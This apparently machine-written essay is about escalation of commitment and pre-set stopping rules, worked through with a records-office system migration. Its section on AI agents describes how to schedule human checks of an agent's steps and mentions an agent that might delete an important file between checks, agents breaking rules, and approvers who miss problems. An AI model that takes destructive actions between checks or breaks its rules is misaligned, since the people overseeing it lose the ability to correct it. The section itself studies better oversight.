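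Self-set rules can fail because people choose lenient ones or because they ignore strict ones when the time comes, as did the brokerage customers who moved their own loss limits. Yet Simonson and Staw found that minimum targets worked even though participants set their own. The executives' result seems the better guide for the records office, because they had more business experience and faced a decision to stop altogether.

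Pala and colleagues object that a fixed condition for stopping discourages people from diagnosing what has gone wrong. A 2007 experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen illustrates the trade-off. Participants answering quiz questions planned either to switch strategy after disappointing feedback or to think about how their strategy was going. Those who had planned to switch did so even if their scores had recently improved, while those who had planned to think switched only if their scores had also been getting worse.

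Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested the second kind of plan in three experiments. In the first, 83 people worked through a version of Staw's case. Some of them first wrote down three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" After bad results, people with the plan gave the division they had chosen about 0.6 standard deviations less money than the other groups did. But the plan also seemed to reduce funding after good results, and the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance, so the plan may simply have made people doubt their first choice.

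The other two experiments used poker hands with real money, so players could stop too early or continue too long. In the third, 102 people planned to think carefully after each new card, planned to decide quickly, or made no plan. The researchers' statistical model implies the following chances of paying for another card.

| Chance of losing the hand | Plan to think carefully | Plan to decide quickly | No plan |
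|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 90% | 65% | 73% | 74% |

This pattern is more useful than a general reduction, because players with the plan gave up more bad hands and kept nearly all the good ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between careful and quick planners was barely statistically significant and most players with a 90 per cent chance of losing still paid. Planning to think also mainly draws people's attention to the bad news, which they may still judge in their own favour.

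### Looking at the project as if it were new

To counter the pull of past spending, an organisation can show people what else they could spend the money on. Pala and colleagues cite two 1986 papers, by McCain and by Northcraft and Neale, in which information about alternatives reduced further investment. However, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin also tested drawing attention to alternatives as one of five aids, and it was not among the two that worked best.

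Pala and colleagues tested business students who had backed a discount strategy for a supermarket chain. After seeing bad results, students who received no help invested a further €624,000 on average. The average was €489,000 for those given a list of factors worth monitoring and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how such factors affect one another. Only the diagram clearly reduced investment compared with no help, and it did not clearly reduce it more than the list did. All the students saw bad results, so the diagram may have made them more cautious rather than better informed.

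Asking "Would we start this project today?" is a simpler aid, but it can mislead when the work is half done, because a project that was not worth starting may still be worth finishing. It is better to ask whether someone who had just taken over the half-finished system would pay $60,000 to complete it or $10,000 to undo it. Undoing it would leave $50,000 for other uses, and the finance director could put that figure on the approval form next to the expected savings.

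Whether this change of viewpoint affects decisions is uncertain. Doerflinger and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer in which groups played city councillors funding a kindergarten. Some groups planned to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions, and these groups escalated less. But the people who built containers for a raw egg mostly advised an imaginary new leader to switch, then kept their own construction. The results may differ because those councillors had planned to make their own decisions from the neutral viewpoint, while the egg builders only gave someone else advice.

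### Fewer and better-placed checks on AI plans

A different problem for people who approve an AI agent's work is that they often get more requests than they can read properly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out which steps an agent should ask its user to check if the aim is to save time.

In their model, one mistake spoils every later step. At a check, the user either confirms that everything since the last check is right or finds and corrects the first mistake, after which the agent redoes the work from there. For each possible next check, the model uses the chance of a mistake at each step to calculate the expected time spent confirming, finding the mistake and redoing the work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

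A simplified example shows why the best schedule usually lies between one check and constant checking. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which goes right with probability p = 0.9. Steps take 20 seconds to redo and always go right the second time. A check takes 10 seconds and finds any mistake at once. If the user checks after every k steps, the average number of steps to redo in each block is

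(1 − p) + (1 − p²) + … + (1 − pᵏ).

| Checks | Average steps to redo | Redoing | Checking | Total extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 4.1 | 83 seconds | 10 seconds | 93 seconds |
| 2 | 2.6 | 53 seconds | 20 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 5 | 1.5 | 29 seconds | 50 seconds | 79 seconds |
| 10, after every step | 1.0 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 120 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The average time per task was 229 seconds with the schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5 per cent. The schedule reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the schedule to the single check.

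These savings depend on users noticing mistakes. Six of each person's seven tasks contained one, so participants had reason to stay alert. In real work, where most requests are harmless, people miss much more, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The model also counts only time, so it could let an agent delete an important file between checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

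Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in a report accompanying the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They recommend matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite guidance in which Singapore's government asks for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits. Agents that prove reliable can then be given more freedom. The researchers also say that people should be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop it, and describe a proposal to group actions so that users can undo them together.

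This should leave approvers with fewer requests and more attention for each, but it does little about commitment. A finance director who wants to prove her first two approvals right can read the third request carefully and still sign it. A filter that rates each step separately would also miss that paying for the third step of the migration makes finishing the better choice. All five steps look equally reversible to it because the contractor can undo any of them for $5,000. Asking an agent for its reasons reduced rule-breaking in one experiment, but that changed the agent's behavior, not the person's willingness to stop.

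### A stopping rule for the records office

The office can combine the better-supported remedies in a rule that it writes before the first step. Suppose an average search takes six minutes in the old system, and the original estimate of $150,000 assumed that the new system would cut this to three. Each minute saved is then worth $50,000. At the review after month two, finishing is worthwhile only if the savings exceed $50,000, so searches must average less than five minutes. The rule could read:

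> On 28 February, before the office pays for the third step, an analyst from another department will time 200 ordinary searches of the migrated records. If they average more than five minutes, the contractor will undo both completed steps with the $10,000 reserved for this. The operations director, who had no part in choosing the system, will decide, and may continue despite a failed test only by naming, in writing, a new fact that changes the expected savings or costs.

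The manager's current estimate of $30,000 corresponds to an average of 5.4 minutes, so the office would go back.

The director's power to make exceptions answers part of Pala and colleagues' objection. The director could consider a supplier's offer to repair the searches for free, but "we have already spent $40,000" would not count as a new fact. Because reversal is automatic, the director has to act to continue, and having to act may itself encourage continuing, so the written reason matters.

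The reserve makes reversing the migration as easy to fund as continuing it. Without a reserve, the manager would have to ask the board for $10,000 to undo the work, while the next $20,000 for the migration would already be in the budget. None of the experiments above tested a reserve, so this argument rests on reasoning alone. The office also needs to keep the old system running until the last review, or there will be nothing to go back to.

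The threshold should change as the work progresses.

| Review at the end of | Savings needed to go on | Longest acceptable average search | Reserve for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $75,000 | 4.5 minutes | $5,000 |
| Month 2 | $50,000 | 5.0 minutes | $10,000 |
| Month 3 | $25,000 | 5.5 minutes | $15,000 |
| Month 4 | $0 | 6.0 minutes | $20,000 |

Someone who proposes looser limits after a bad test might be trying to save the project, which is a good reason to write down all four at the start.

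### The cost of stopping good projects

A strict stopping rule can easily do more harm than escalation. After month two, if the new system will save only $30,000, finishing the migration leaves the office $20,000 worse off than going back. But if the system will save the original $150,000, finishing nets $90,000 and going back costs $10,000, so stopping by mistake leaves the office $100,000 worse off.

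Suppose 100 offices are at this point, 70 with good systems and 30 with bad ones. If all of them continue, they lose $600,000 compared with perfect decisions. If they instead adopt a rule that stops 80 per cent of the bad migrations and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones, the six bad migrations that continue cost $120,000 and the seven good ones that stop cost $700,000, a total of $820,000. A rule that stops 80 per cent of the bad migrations saves money only if it stops fewer than about 7 per cent of the good ones.

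Repeated reviews raise the chance of wrongly stopping a good project. If each of four reviews had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, together they would stop about 19 per cent of good projects.

Better measurement reduces such mistakes. Suppose the true average search time is 4.8 minutes, so the office should finish the migration, and individual searches typically vary from that average by about two minutes. A test of 20 searches would wrongly stop the migration about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a test of 200. If the office repeated the longer test after a failure and went back only if both failed, the chance of wrongly stopping would fall below 1 per cent. A system with a true average of 5.4 minutes would still almost always fail both tests.

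Repeating the test doesn't help if the measure is misleading. Staff who are still learning the new system may search slowly in February and much faster by June. The office should therefore decide before the first step whether and how much to allow for this, perhaps using the learning times of other offices that bought the same system.
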